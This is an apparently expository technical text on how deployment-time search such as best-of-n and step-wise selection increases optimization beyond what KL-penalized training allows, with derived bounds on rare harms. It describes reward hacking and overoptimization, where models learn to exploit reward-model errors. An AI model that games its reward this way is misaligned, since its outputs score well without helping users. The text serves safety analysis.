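# How search at deployment adds to the optimization of cautiously trained AI policies

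## The problem: a cautious policy inside a search procedure

Developers often train an AI model to raise a numerical score while limiting how far training may move the model from where it started. This limit is a precaution, because the score only approximates what the developers want, and a model that moves a long way toward higher scores can produce worse outputs. After training, they may run the model inside a search procedure, which here means any use of computation at deployment that generates options and selects among them. Each round of selection optimizes further, and the training limit does not apply to it.

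For example, suppose a developer trains a chatbot against a reward model, a second neural network that scores answers, and subtracts a penalty for departures from an earlier version of the chatbot. By the end of training, the chatbot has departed from that version by 8 nats, a unit defined in the next part. At deployment, the developer draws 64 answers to each question, scores them all with the same reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n sampling, here with n = 64.

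OpenAI built nearly this system in 2021. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model, drew up to 64 answers per question, and kept the one the reward model ranked highest. Similar systems are now common. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025, last revised November 2026) reports that "Pro" tiers of chat products often use techniques related to best-of-n, and that models can write thousands of tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before they answer a hard question.

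### From the reference policy to the trained policy

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. The reference policy is the model before optimization against the score, and developers measure departures from it. For a chatbot, it is usually a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating human-written examples. The trained policy is the model after optimization, sampled once without search.

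The proxy score is the measurable quantity that training or search maximizes. The true value is what the proxy score is meant to stand for, such as how much an answer helps the person who asked. In the chatbot, the proxy score is the reward model's output. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, describe how developers usually fit such a model. Annotators read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The standard assumption is that the probability of their choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between two hidden scores:

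P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the annotator picks A. The developer then adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The reward model makes errors because annotators disagree and make mistakes, the number of comparisons is finite, and the network may be unable to represent what people care about. According to Lambert, these errors lead models to learn, for example, to write long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and some learn to repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

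Selection makes these errors matter more than their average size would suggest. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) distinguish several mechanisms, two of which apply directly to the chatbot. First, when a score is true value plus noise, picking the highest-scoring output partly selects for favorable noise, so its true value is on average lower than its score. Second, strong optimization can reach outputs unlike any on which the score and the true value were correlated. Demski and Garrabrant call this case extremal and warn that there may be no sign of it while optimization is weak.

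Overoptimization is the stage at which raising the proxy score further lowers the true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced it under controlled conditions. Human labels are expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimized against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n. With both methods, the large model's score first rose and then fell. The experiment used GPT-3-era models and a synthetic judge, but the problem persists. Lambert still calls overoptimization unavoidable when the reward is itself a learned model.

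The usual protection is a KL penalty. KL divergence is the average log ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first. For a trained policy π and a reference policy π_ref, answering a fixed question,

KL(π‖π_ref) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The ratio inside the logarithm is a density ratio, which in this text always means how many times likelier an output is under the final system than under the reference policy. Without search, the final system is the trained policy. A divergence of 8 nats then means that the density ratio of the chatbot's answers has a geometric average of e⁸, or about 3,000. Over a 400-token answer, this is an average of only 0.02 nats per token, a shift of about 2% in each token's probability.

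Training with a KL penalty of strength β looks for the policy that maximizes

(average proxy score under π) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

A smaller β allows more optimization. The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the proxy score, and Z is the sum of the numerator over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof starts by rearranging the formula to get r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the training objective gives β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the result in much the same way and traces the formula through statistical physics and control theory, where it was well known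 long before language model researchers rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference policy as a prior belief and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence that updates it.

To see what β does, suppose a question has only two possible answers. The reference policy gives the first a probability of 90% and the second 10%, and the second scores one point higher. With β = 1, training raises the second answer's probability to 23%, with a divergence of 0.07 nats from the reference policy. With β = 0.25, the probability rises to 86% and the divergence to 1.6 nats. With β = 0.1, the first answer's probability falls nearly to zero.

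*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the formula reweights the reference policy, so it cannot create outputs that the reference policy rules out. This is weak protection in a language model, which gives almost every string some small probability. The penalty also doesn't make the score more accurate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage by limiting how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues similarly found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given divergence, the large model's score was the same with or without the penalty. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

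Lambert lists several reasoning models whose developers dropped the KL penalty because the training runs are longer and because a score based on whether an answer is correct is less prone to overoptimization. These models have no explicit KL limit for search to bypass, so any such limit has to be added at deployment.

### Other forms of caution

A pessimism margin is an amount subtracted from a score in proportion to the score's estimated uncertainty. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. Suppose one answer averages 3.0 points with a spread of 1.0, another averages 2.0 with a spread of 0.2, and the margin is twice the spread. The adjusted scores are 1.0 and 1.6, so the answer with the lower average ranks first. The method depends on the models' scores differing where they are wrong. If the models all learned the same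 mistake from the same data, the margin is close to zero for answers affected by that mistake.

A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution instead of taking the maximum. Demski and Garrabrant explain how this guarantees a limit on the error from a flawed proxy score. If the proxy overestimates the true value by at most c on average across the trusted distribution, the expected overestimate of the quantilizer's choice is at most c/q, because in the worst case all of the error sits in the top fraction q. With q = 1%, that is at most a hundred times c. Demski and Garrabrant also doubt how far this helps in practice, because someone has to supply the trusted distribution and estimate c, and because lowering q keeps looking like an improvement until it causes a failure, which may be sudden.

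An impact penalty is an amount subtracted from the task score for side effects. It suits agents that act in the world better than chatbots. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to fix one bug and penalize it for every change to unrelated files, compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The measure of side effects is also a proxy, so a plan can do harm that the measure doesn't capture.

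### Kinds of search

Best-of-n draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that this procedure is in effect a new policy, since it maps a prompt to a random answer, and that it requires no training. Any caution it has comes from keeping n small, because the risk that the chosen output scored highest only through an error in the reward model grows with n.

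Tree search selects among partial outputs. It generates several possible next steps, estimates how promising each one is, and uses its remaining computation to extend the ones with the highest estimates. A single answer may therefore result from dozens of selections, each based on an estimate that can be wrong.

Repeated sampling with a checker draws outputs until one passes a test. For example, a programming system can write candidate programs until one passes a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's behavior. The proxy score is pass or fail. This score is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

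When a model reasons at length, the search happens inside a single output. The model writes out an approach, checks it, abandons it and tries another before committing to an answer. The amount of selection is harder to measure because no separate program does the selecting.

### Why the training penalty misses later selection

During training, the software computes the KL penalty from single samples. In the usual procedure, which Lambert describes, the model writes one answer, and the software computes the log probability of each token under the current model and under the reference policy. It adds up the differences, multiplies the sum by β and subtracts the result from the score. Averaged over many answers, the sum of the differences is a sound estimate of how far the policy diverges from the reference when it is sampled once.

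Best-of-64 doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer who recomputed the divergence over all 64 candidates would still find an average of 8 nats. But the user receives only the highest-scoring candidate, which is not a typical sample.

Suppose that 1% of the trained policy's answers are flawed but outscore every sound answer because of an error in the reward model. If the chatbot samples one answer, it returns a flawed one 1% of the time. If it samples 64 and returns the one with the highest score, that chance rises to 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. The developer's training logs are the same in both cases. Pessimism margins and impact penalties also don't limit the effect of this search if the developer applies them only during training.

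Long reasoning is a partial exception. If a model reasons at length in training, and the developer computes the penalty over the reasoning as well as the answer, the penalty covers that search, but only up to the reasoning lengths used in training.

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) observe that developers rarely serve a trained policy as it is. They therefore treat the deployment procedure as a function that takes one probability distribution over outputs and returns another. Users receive outputs from the returned distribution, but the training penalty constrains the original one.

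This raises two questions, which the rest of this text discusses. The first is how selection in training and selection in search combine. Best-of-64 alone moves the output distribution by at most about 3.2 nats, but the chatbot's total is not simply 8 plus 3.2. The benefits don't simply add up either. In the WebGPT experiments, people preferred the best of 64 answers from the model without reinforcement learning to a single answer from that model 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning but no search, the figure was 58% against the same baseline. Doing both gave little improvement over best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this is because both methods optimized the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, and because reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, which left less to choose from. These results come from one system with one reward model,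 so they don't establish what happens in general.

The other question is whether the limit must cover the final system. A whole-system limit restricts how far the final outputs, after training and search, may depart from the reference policy. Balashankar and colleagues optimize the quality of outputs after search but apply their KL penalty to the trained policy, because the penalty is meant to preserve the model's earlier abilities. That aim is reasonable, but it differs from protecting users against errors in the score. The quantilizer's guarantee, for instance, depends on no output becoming more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Applying best-of-64 to a quantilizer can multiply that ratio by up to 64, which loosens the bound on the error by the same factor.

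## Choosing what to measure

A developer who wants to limit the final system has to choose which quantity to limit, and the main options are the KL divergence, the largest density ratio, the average density ratio, the proxy score and the measured rate of bad behavior. The choice matters most for rare harms. Suppose the reference policy gives usable instructions for making a weapon once in a billion answers. A limit on one of these quantities can keep that rate below one in ten million, while a reasonable-looking limit on another lets it rise to 40%.

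Best-of-n is a convenient test case because simple formulas describe its effect on the output distribution. To isolate the effect of search, we first assume that it draws its candidates from the reference policy, with no training in between.

### KL divergence

Rank all possible answers to a question by proxy score, and give each answer a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that a random answer from the reference policy scores no higher. If no single answer is likely, the positions of random answers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest of n positions. The highest position is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the returned position is the derivative of this, n uⁿ⁻¹. Under the reference policy the density is 1 everywhere, so n uⁿ⁻¹ is also the density ratio at position u. Averaging its logarithm gives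 the KL divergence:

KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log u du = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step follows because the second integral equals −1/n. For n = 64 the result is 3.17 nats, and each further doubling of n adds about 0.69.

For years researchers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Real answers come in lumps of probability, so an answer with probability b − a occupies a whole interval of positions, from a to b. Best-of-n returns it whenever the highest position falls in that interval, which has probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The answer therefore contributes

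(bⁿ − aⁿ) × log((bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a))

to the true divergence. The formula instead integrates over the interval, as if the density ratio rose smoothly from n aⁿ⁻¹ to n bⁿ⁻¹. In reality the answer has a single density ratio, which is the average of those values. The function x log x is convex, so applying it to an average gives at most the average of its values. Each answer's true contribution is therefore no larger than its share of the integral, and adding up the answers gives the bound. The proof assumes that no two answers tie in score.

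The formula greatly overestimates the divergence when there are few plausible answers. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the reference policy gives two answers with equal probability, and one scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula was well above the true value at about 20 draws for questions like "What is the capital of France?"

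For long answers the formula is accurate. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest answer. At n = 64, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if no answer is likelier than about one in 800,000. For short answers a developer can use a second upper bound, the average over returned answers of

log((1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p)

where p is the answer's probability under the reference policy. In the two-answer example this gives almost exactly log 2. For long answers it is nearly 1 nat too high, so it makes sense to compute both bounds and use the lower one. An overestimate is at least an error on the safe side. A developer who uses the simple formula to enforce a KL limit will stop the search earlier than the limit requires.

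### What a KL limit allows

A KL limit says little about rare harms, even when the developer measures the divergence perfectly. Let p be the probability of some harm under the reference policy and P its probability under the final system. Sorting all outputs into just two groups, harmful and harmless, cannot increase the divergence, by the same convexity argument as before. Therefore

KL ≥ P log(P/p) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − p))

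The right-hand side equals P log(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P. That entropy is at most log 2. Rearranging gives

P ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/p)

For a one-in-a-billion harm, log(1/p) is 20.7. The chatbot in the opening example has a divergence of 8 nats, so the bound is 8.69/20.7, or 0.42. The bound reaches 1 at about 20 nats and then rules out nothing.

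This bound is nearly the best possible. A policy that produced the harm in 41.8% of its answers, but otherwise matched the reference policy, would stay within 8 nats. Raising the harm's rate from one in a billion to one in a hundred takes only 0.15 nats, although it makes the harm ten million times as likely. The divergence needed to reach a given rate grows with the logarithm of the harm's rarity under the reference policy, so for a harm a thousand times rarer, the bound at 8 nats is still 0.31.

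These are worst cases. A chatbot can also use up 8 nats on changes of tone, length and formatting, with no effect on weapon instructions. The KL figure is the same in both cases, and which one happens depends on what the proxy score rewards.

KL limits are also weak for averages once the search is moderately strong. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard inequality to show that if the true reward lies between 0 and R_max, its average can rise by at most R_max × √(KL/2). The same inequality limits how far it can fall. At 2 nats the limit equals R_max, the whole range of the reward, so it no longer constrains the average. The best-of-n formula for KL passes 2 nats at n = 20.

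### The largest density ratio

Best-of-n can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the n draws is harmful, and the probability of that is at most n times the probability for a single draw. With 64 draws, a one-in-a-billion chance of harm rises to at most 64 in a billion. The same reasoning applies to any individual answer, so the density ratio of best-of-n to the policy it samples from can't exceed n.

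The limit holds for any reward model, even one that gives its highest scores to the harmful answers, and it holds even if an attacker controls the selection. It requires only that the system draw n independent candidates from the reference policy and return one of them unchanged.

A quantilizer has the same kind of guarantee, with 1/q in place of n. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of an agent that trades stocks for profit and has no regard for whether it crashes the market. Suppose each action y has a cost c(y) that is never negative, and that nobody knows how to write this cost into the agent's goal. The quantilizer's density ratios are at most 1/q, so

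expected cost = average, over actions drawn from the reference policy, of (density ratio × c(y)) ≤ (1/q) × (reference policy's expected cost)

If the reference policy causes a tenth of a cent of damage per action on average, a quantilizer with q = 1/64 causes at most 6.4 cents per action on average. Best-of-64 has the same guarantee. The developer needs to estimate the reference policy's average damage but doesn't have to identify the damaging actions. The estimate must include rare disasters, because a one-in-a-billion action that causes ten billion dollars of damage adds ten dollars to the average.

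The guarantee is therefore only as good as the reference policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied agents that receive a false reward in some situations, such as a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. They found that quantilizing may help when situations with high reward greatly outnumber the corrupted ones. If a thousand situations score highly and ten of these are corrupted, a random choice among them lands on a corrupted one 1% of the time, while an agent that seeks the maximum may head directly for one. Random choice helps little if most of the high scores are false.

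The largest density ratio is harder to limit for a trained policy than for best-of-n, where the limit follows from the procedure. Sampling can't establish a trained policy's largest ratio, because it may belong to an output that never appears in testing. With a KL penalty of strength β, the exact solution given earlier has density ratios of at most exp(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. This limit can be very large. If R is 10, it is about 22,000 when β is 1 and about 485 million when β is 0.5. It also may not apply in practice, because real training may miss the exact solution and many reward models have no fixed range of scores.

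### The average density ratio

The average density ratio is the mean of the density ratio over the final system's own outputs:

C = sum over y of π(y)² / π_ref(y)

where π is here the distribution of the final outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call it coverage, because it measures how well the reference policy covers the outputs of another policy. A lower value means better coverage. Other papers use the chi-squared divergence, which is usually C − 1. For best-of-n, the density ratio at position u is n uⁿ⁻¹, so

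C = ∫₀¹ (n uⁿ⁻¹)² du = n²/(2n − 1)

At n = 64 this is 4,096/127, or about 32. For large n it is close to n/2. As with KL divergence, probability concentrated on individual outcomes makes the true value lower.

The main use of C is to limit the damage from reward-model error. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product in terms of the averages of the squares, gives

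average size of the error on final outputs ≤ √(C × ε²)

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the typical error is 0.1, so that ε² is 0.01. After best-of-64, the average error can be as large as √(32 × 0.01), or 0.57. A developer can estimate ε² from ordinary samples of the reference policy, before building any search. The bound is pessimistic unless the errors are concentrated in the highest-scoring answers, but that assumption is plausible because best-of-n selects those answers. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) finds the same factor in its analysis of how search goes wrong. Because these errors limit the benefit of best-of-n, they also affect the choice of n.

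For a harm with reference probability p, the same inequality gives P ≤ √(C × p). The table compares the three ceilings for a one-in-a-billion harm under best-of-64.

| Quantity | Value for best-of-64 | Highest rate of the harm it allows |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3.17 nats | 19% |
| Average density ratio | 32 | 0.018% |
| Largest density ratio | 64 | 0.0000064% |

All three rows describe the same system, and its actual rate is no higher than the last figure. The exponential of the KL divergence, here 24, never exceeds the average density ratio, which never exceeds the largest ratio. A limit on the largest ratio therefore also limits the other two quantities, but a limit on the KL divergence does not limit either ratio.

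A trained policy's average ratio, C, can be far larger than its KL divergence. Suppose the chatbot's log density ratios follow a normal distribution with an average of 8 nats. The standard deviation must then be 4 nats for the probabilities to sum to 1, and C is e¹⁶, or about 9 million. C is also hard to estimate from samples, because most of the average comes from outputs with log ratios near 24, and only about three outputs in 100,000 have log ratios that high. A few thousand samples would probably give far too low an estimate.

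### Heavy-tailed errors

A penalty on KL divergence can also fail to limit the proxy score when that score has a heavy tail under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in this case, for any average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that score while staying within the limit.

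The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and making scores above t occur with probability c/t. Each of these scores exceeds t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p_t), where p_t is the reference probability of a score above t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

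For example, let p_t = 1/t³, c = 10 and t = one million. The reference policy scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ answers, and the new policy does so once in 100,000. The average score rises by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with p_t = e⁻ᵗ, the same construction would have a KL divergence of almost 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed example, the density ratios are large even though the KL divergence is small. The average ratio is about 10⁸ and the largest is 10¹³, so a limit of 64 on either would rule out the new policy.

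If the true value has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference policy has almost the same average true value, even though its proxy score is much higher. Kwa and colleagues found a similar problem in a simple model of search that keeps only outputs above a score threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the selected outputs back to where it started, because the search ends up selecting only for error.

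When the errors are independent of the true value and have light tails, as in a normal distribution, lowering β keeps raising the true value as long as better outputs exist. The exact solution weights each output by exp(r(y)/β). If the score r is true value plus error, this weight is the product of a factor for true value and a factor for error. Because the errors are independent of the true value, the second factor doesn't change the effect of the first.

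To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the average answer, and its probability under the chat model was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that gave this output 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. These results are reassuring about the two models tested, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors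 are light-tailed.

The finding seems to conflict with the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed, since light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause any. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that the features which inflate a score also make the answer worse. They give an example in which dependence limits what selection achieves, even though errors average zero at every level of true value. The true value follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have no error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that middle range with large errors, so in the limit selection cannot raise the average true value above 1, whereas with independent errors it could rise indefinitely.

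Hsu and colleagues later estimated the shape of the score distribution separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers to each, and found wide variation from light to heavy tails. However, they use "heavy tail" differently from Kwa and colleagues. They scale scores to a maximum of 1 and call a tail heavy when many answers score close to that maximum. A capped score cannot have a heavy tail in Kwa and colleagues' sense. The result from Hsu and colleagues therefore supports adjusting the search to the prompt, but it isn't evidence that reward models make unbounded errors.

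Capping the score is a simple defense against this failure, and a pass-or-fail test is already capped. But a cap can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A cap also doesn't guard against harmful outputs that score well but not exceptionally.

### The proxy score

The proxy score is the easiest quantity to monitor, since the search computes it anyway. The main evidence for using it comes from the 2022 comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning by Gao and colleagues, described earlier. Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The proxy models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy in the main experiments had 1.2 billion.

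They measured distance from the initial policy as d = √KL and fitted a curve to the gold score for each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β_fit × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β_fit × log d)

The coefficients α and β_fit differ between the two methods, and β_fit is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The gold score of the initial policy is set to zero. In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β_fit) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

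Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller β_fit, so the eventual decline was gentler. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is weak evidence that a limit tuned on one model would suit another, because only two policy sizes were compared.

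Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and far more before the gold score started to fall. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous policy, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may not affect either score. A KL limit that worked well in training can therefore be much too loose for search.

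The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score than search did to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another measure of how much optimization has taken place, and it is better than KL divergence for comparing training with search. Their results on the KL penalty support this. The penalty acted like early stopping, but it also raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score, which widened the gap between the two scores.

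However, the proxy score cannot rule out rare harms. An average gain of 0.1 points could mean that every answer improved slightly, or that one answer in a hundred gained 10 points by exploiting an error. The full distribution of scores helps distinguish these cases, but it would not reveal a harmful answer with an ordinary score.

### Measured rates of bad behavior

The most direct approach is to run the final system and count its failures. This accounts for any dependence between the reward model's errors and the true value, whereas the formulas either ignore that dependence or assume the worst case. In the opening example, 1% of answers were flawed but outscored every sound answer. Under the density-ratio limit, best-of-64 could return a flawed answer up to 64% of the time, and the actual rate is 47%. If the reward model had scored those answers low, the actual rate would be close to zero,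 but the limit would still be 64%.

Counting failures has revealed overoptimization on current kinds of tasks. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-n on grade-school math problems with known answers. As n grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. Hsu and colleagues typically saw the same reversal on math and multiple-choice questions, using three language models, four reward models and n up to 1,024. A developer tracking only the reward model's score would have missed the drop in accuracy.

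Such tests are cheaper than they look, because a single pool of answers can serve for many values of n. Hsu and colleagues generated 4,096 answers per prompt and drew smaller sets from this pool. There is also an exact method. Rank the m answers in a pool from the lowest score to the highest. If n of them are picked at random, the answer at rank i is the best of the set with probability

(number of ways to choose n − 1 answers from the i − 1 below it) / (number of ways to choose n answers from m)

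Once someone has checked which answers in the pool are flawed, adding up these probabilities for the flawed answers gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate at that n. The developer can then see at what n the rate starts to climb.

This method is impractical for rare harms. If N independent tests produce no failures, the true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Ten thousand clean tests rule out rates above 0.03%. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion would take three billion clean tests, each with 64 draws.

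For these harms, a developer can test the reference policy and multiply the resulting ceiling on its harm rate by the density-ratio limit. With the same number of draws, this gives the same ceiling as testing the final system. N tests of best-of-64 use 64N draws and give a ceiling of 3/N. Testing the reference policy on 64N draws gives a ceiling of 3/(64N) for a single answer, which becomes 3/N when multiplied by 64. This requires checking 64 times as many answers for harm, but the result holds for any way of choosing among 64 draws. It therefore remains valid if the developer later replaces the reward model, whereas a developer who had tested the final system directly would have to test it again.

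The results of both kinds of test apply only to the mix of questions used. The density-ratio limit holds for each question separately, with p as the reference policy's failure rate on that question. A harm that occurs once in a billion answers overall may occur once in a hundred when a user asks for it, and 64 draws can then raise its probability to nearly one half.

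## Measuring what tree search, step-by-step search and retries add

Best-of-n selects once, among complete answers. A search that selects at every step can move the outputs much further from the reference policy with the same number of draws. The calculations for step-by-step selection and retries again assume that the draws come from the reference policy, without any further training.

### Selecting at every step

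Suppose a model solves a math problem in 20 steps. At each step it draws four candidates for the next step, a scorer rates them, and the system keeps the best one and continues from there. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, both under this system and under the reference policy. The log of the density ratio is therefore a sum over steps, and so is its average:

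KL(whole answer) = sum over steps of the average KL divergence at that step, given the steps before it

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. Each step is a best-of-4 choice, which adds log 4 − 3/4 = 0.64 nats, so 20 steps add 12.7 nats. A single best-of-80 choice among complete answers also takes 80 draws, but it adds only 3.4 nats. The other measures differ even more:

| Quantity | Best of 4 at each of 20 steps | Best of 80 complete answers |
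|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 12.7 nats | 3.4 nats |
| Average density ratio | 15 million | 40 |
| Largest density ratio | 1.1 trillion | 80 |

Eighty complete answers contain 20 times as much text as 80 steps. If limited to the amount of text in 80 steps, best-of-n could compare only four complete answers, which would give 0.64 nats. It would need about 900,000 answers to reach 12.7 nats.

These figures assume independent candidates and no tied scores. Like the best-of-n formula, they are upper bounds, and they are far too high when most steps have only one or two plausible continuations.

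The example is realistic. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a search with four candidates per step and at most 20 steps, although it keeps several partial answers at once. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses the same kind of bound for selecting among blocks of tokens, multiplying the best-of-n formula by the number of blocks. It focuses on divergences below 10 nats because policies beyond that show clear signs of overfitting to the score. The bound can pass 10 nats even with settings that look modest. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), which selects among blocks of 16 tokens, it rises from 2.9 nats with two candidates per block to 9.4 with four and 27.7 with sixteen.

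Some methods adjust the probability of every token according to an estimate of future reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves a bound of T × B/β for these methods, where T is the number of tokens, B the largest possible estimate and β the strength of the penalty. This bound also grows in proportion to length, so a setting that is cautious for short answers may not be cautious for long ones.

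The extra divergence does raise the proxy score. Suppose an answer has 20 steps, each step's score follows a standard normal distribution, and the answer's score is the sum. The best of four draws averages 1.03, so step-by-step selection raises the total by about 20.6 points. Best-of-80 raises it by only 10.9, because high and low steps within an answer mostly cancel out. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes sums of this kind and likewise finds that selecting among whole blocks becomes inefficient as the blocks get longer. Step-by-step selection is a much stronger optimizer, and it also optimizes more strongly for the scorer's errors.

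How much step-by-step selection can increase a rare harm depends heavily on how the harm is spread over the steps. Suppose an answer is harmful only if all 20 steps go a certain way, and the reference policy takes each of these steps with probability 35.5%. The whole sequence then occurs about once in a billion answers. If the scorer always ranks the harmful continuation highest, a step goes that way whenever at least one of four candidates does, which has probability 1 − 0.645⁴, or 83%. The chance that all 20 steps go that way is then 2.2%, while best-of-80 could raise it to at most 80 in a billion. But if the harm comes from one step whose probability never exceeds one in a billion, whatever came before, step-by-step selection can't raise the chance of harm above 80 in a billion either.

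### Beam search with imperfect scores

Beam search keeps several partial answers instead of one. At each step it extends all of them, scores the extensions and keeps the best few. The number it keeps is the beam width. Beirami and colleagues treat selection by blocks as a simple form of beam search, but the chain-rule calculation doesn't apply directly to wider beams, because whether a partial answer is kept depends on the other candidates.

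The scores usually come from a step-level reward model, a network trained to judge unfinished solutions. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, study what happens when these scores contain random errors. They call a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the correct answer. Search with a beam width of 1 fails at a step if any dead end outscores every viable candidate. They bound the probability of failure from below by choosing a cutoff and multiplying the chance that all viable candidates score below it by the chance that at least one dead end scores above it. The search cannot recover from a failure, so its chance of surviving every step is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

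For example, suppose each step offers one viable candidate and three dead ends, and the viable one is better by two standard deviations of the scoring error. Their method then gives a lower bound of 6.5% on the probability of failure per step. The actual probability is about 18%, so the chance of still being on a viable path after 20 steps is 2%. A wider beam helps, because a beam of width w loses its last viable candidate only if at least w dead ends outscore it. But *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs problems in which beam search fails unless its width grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

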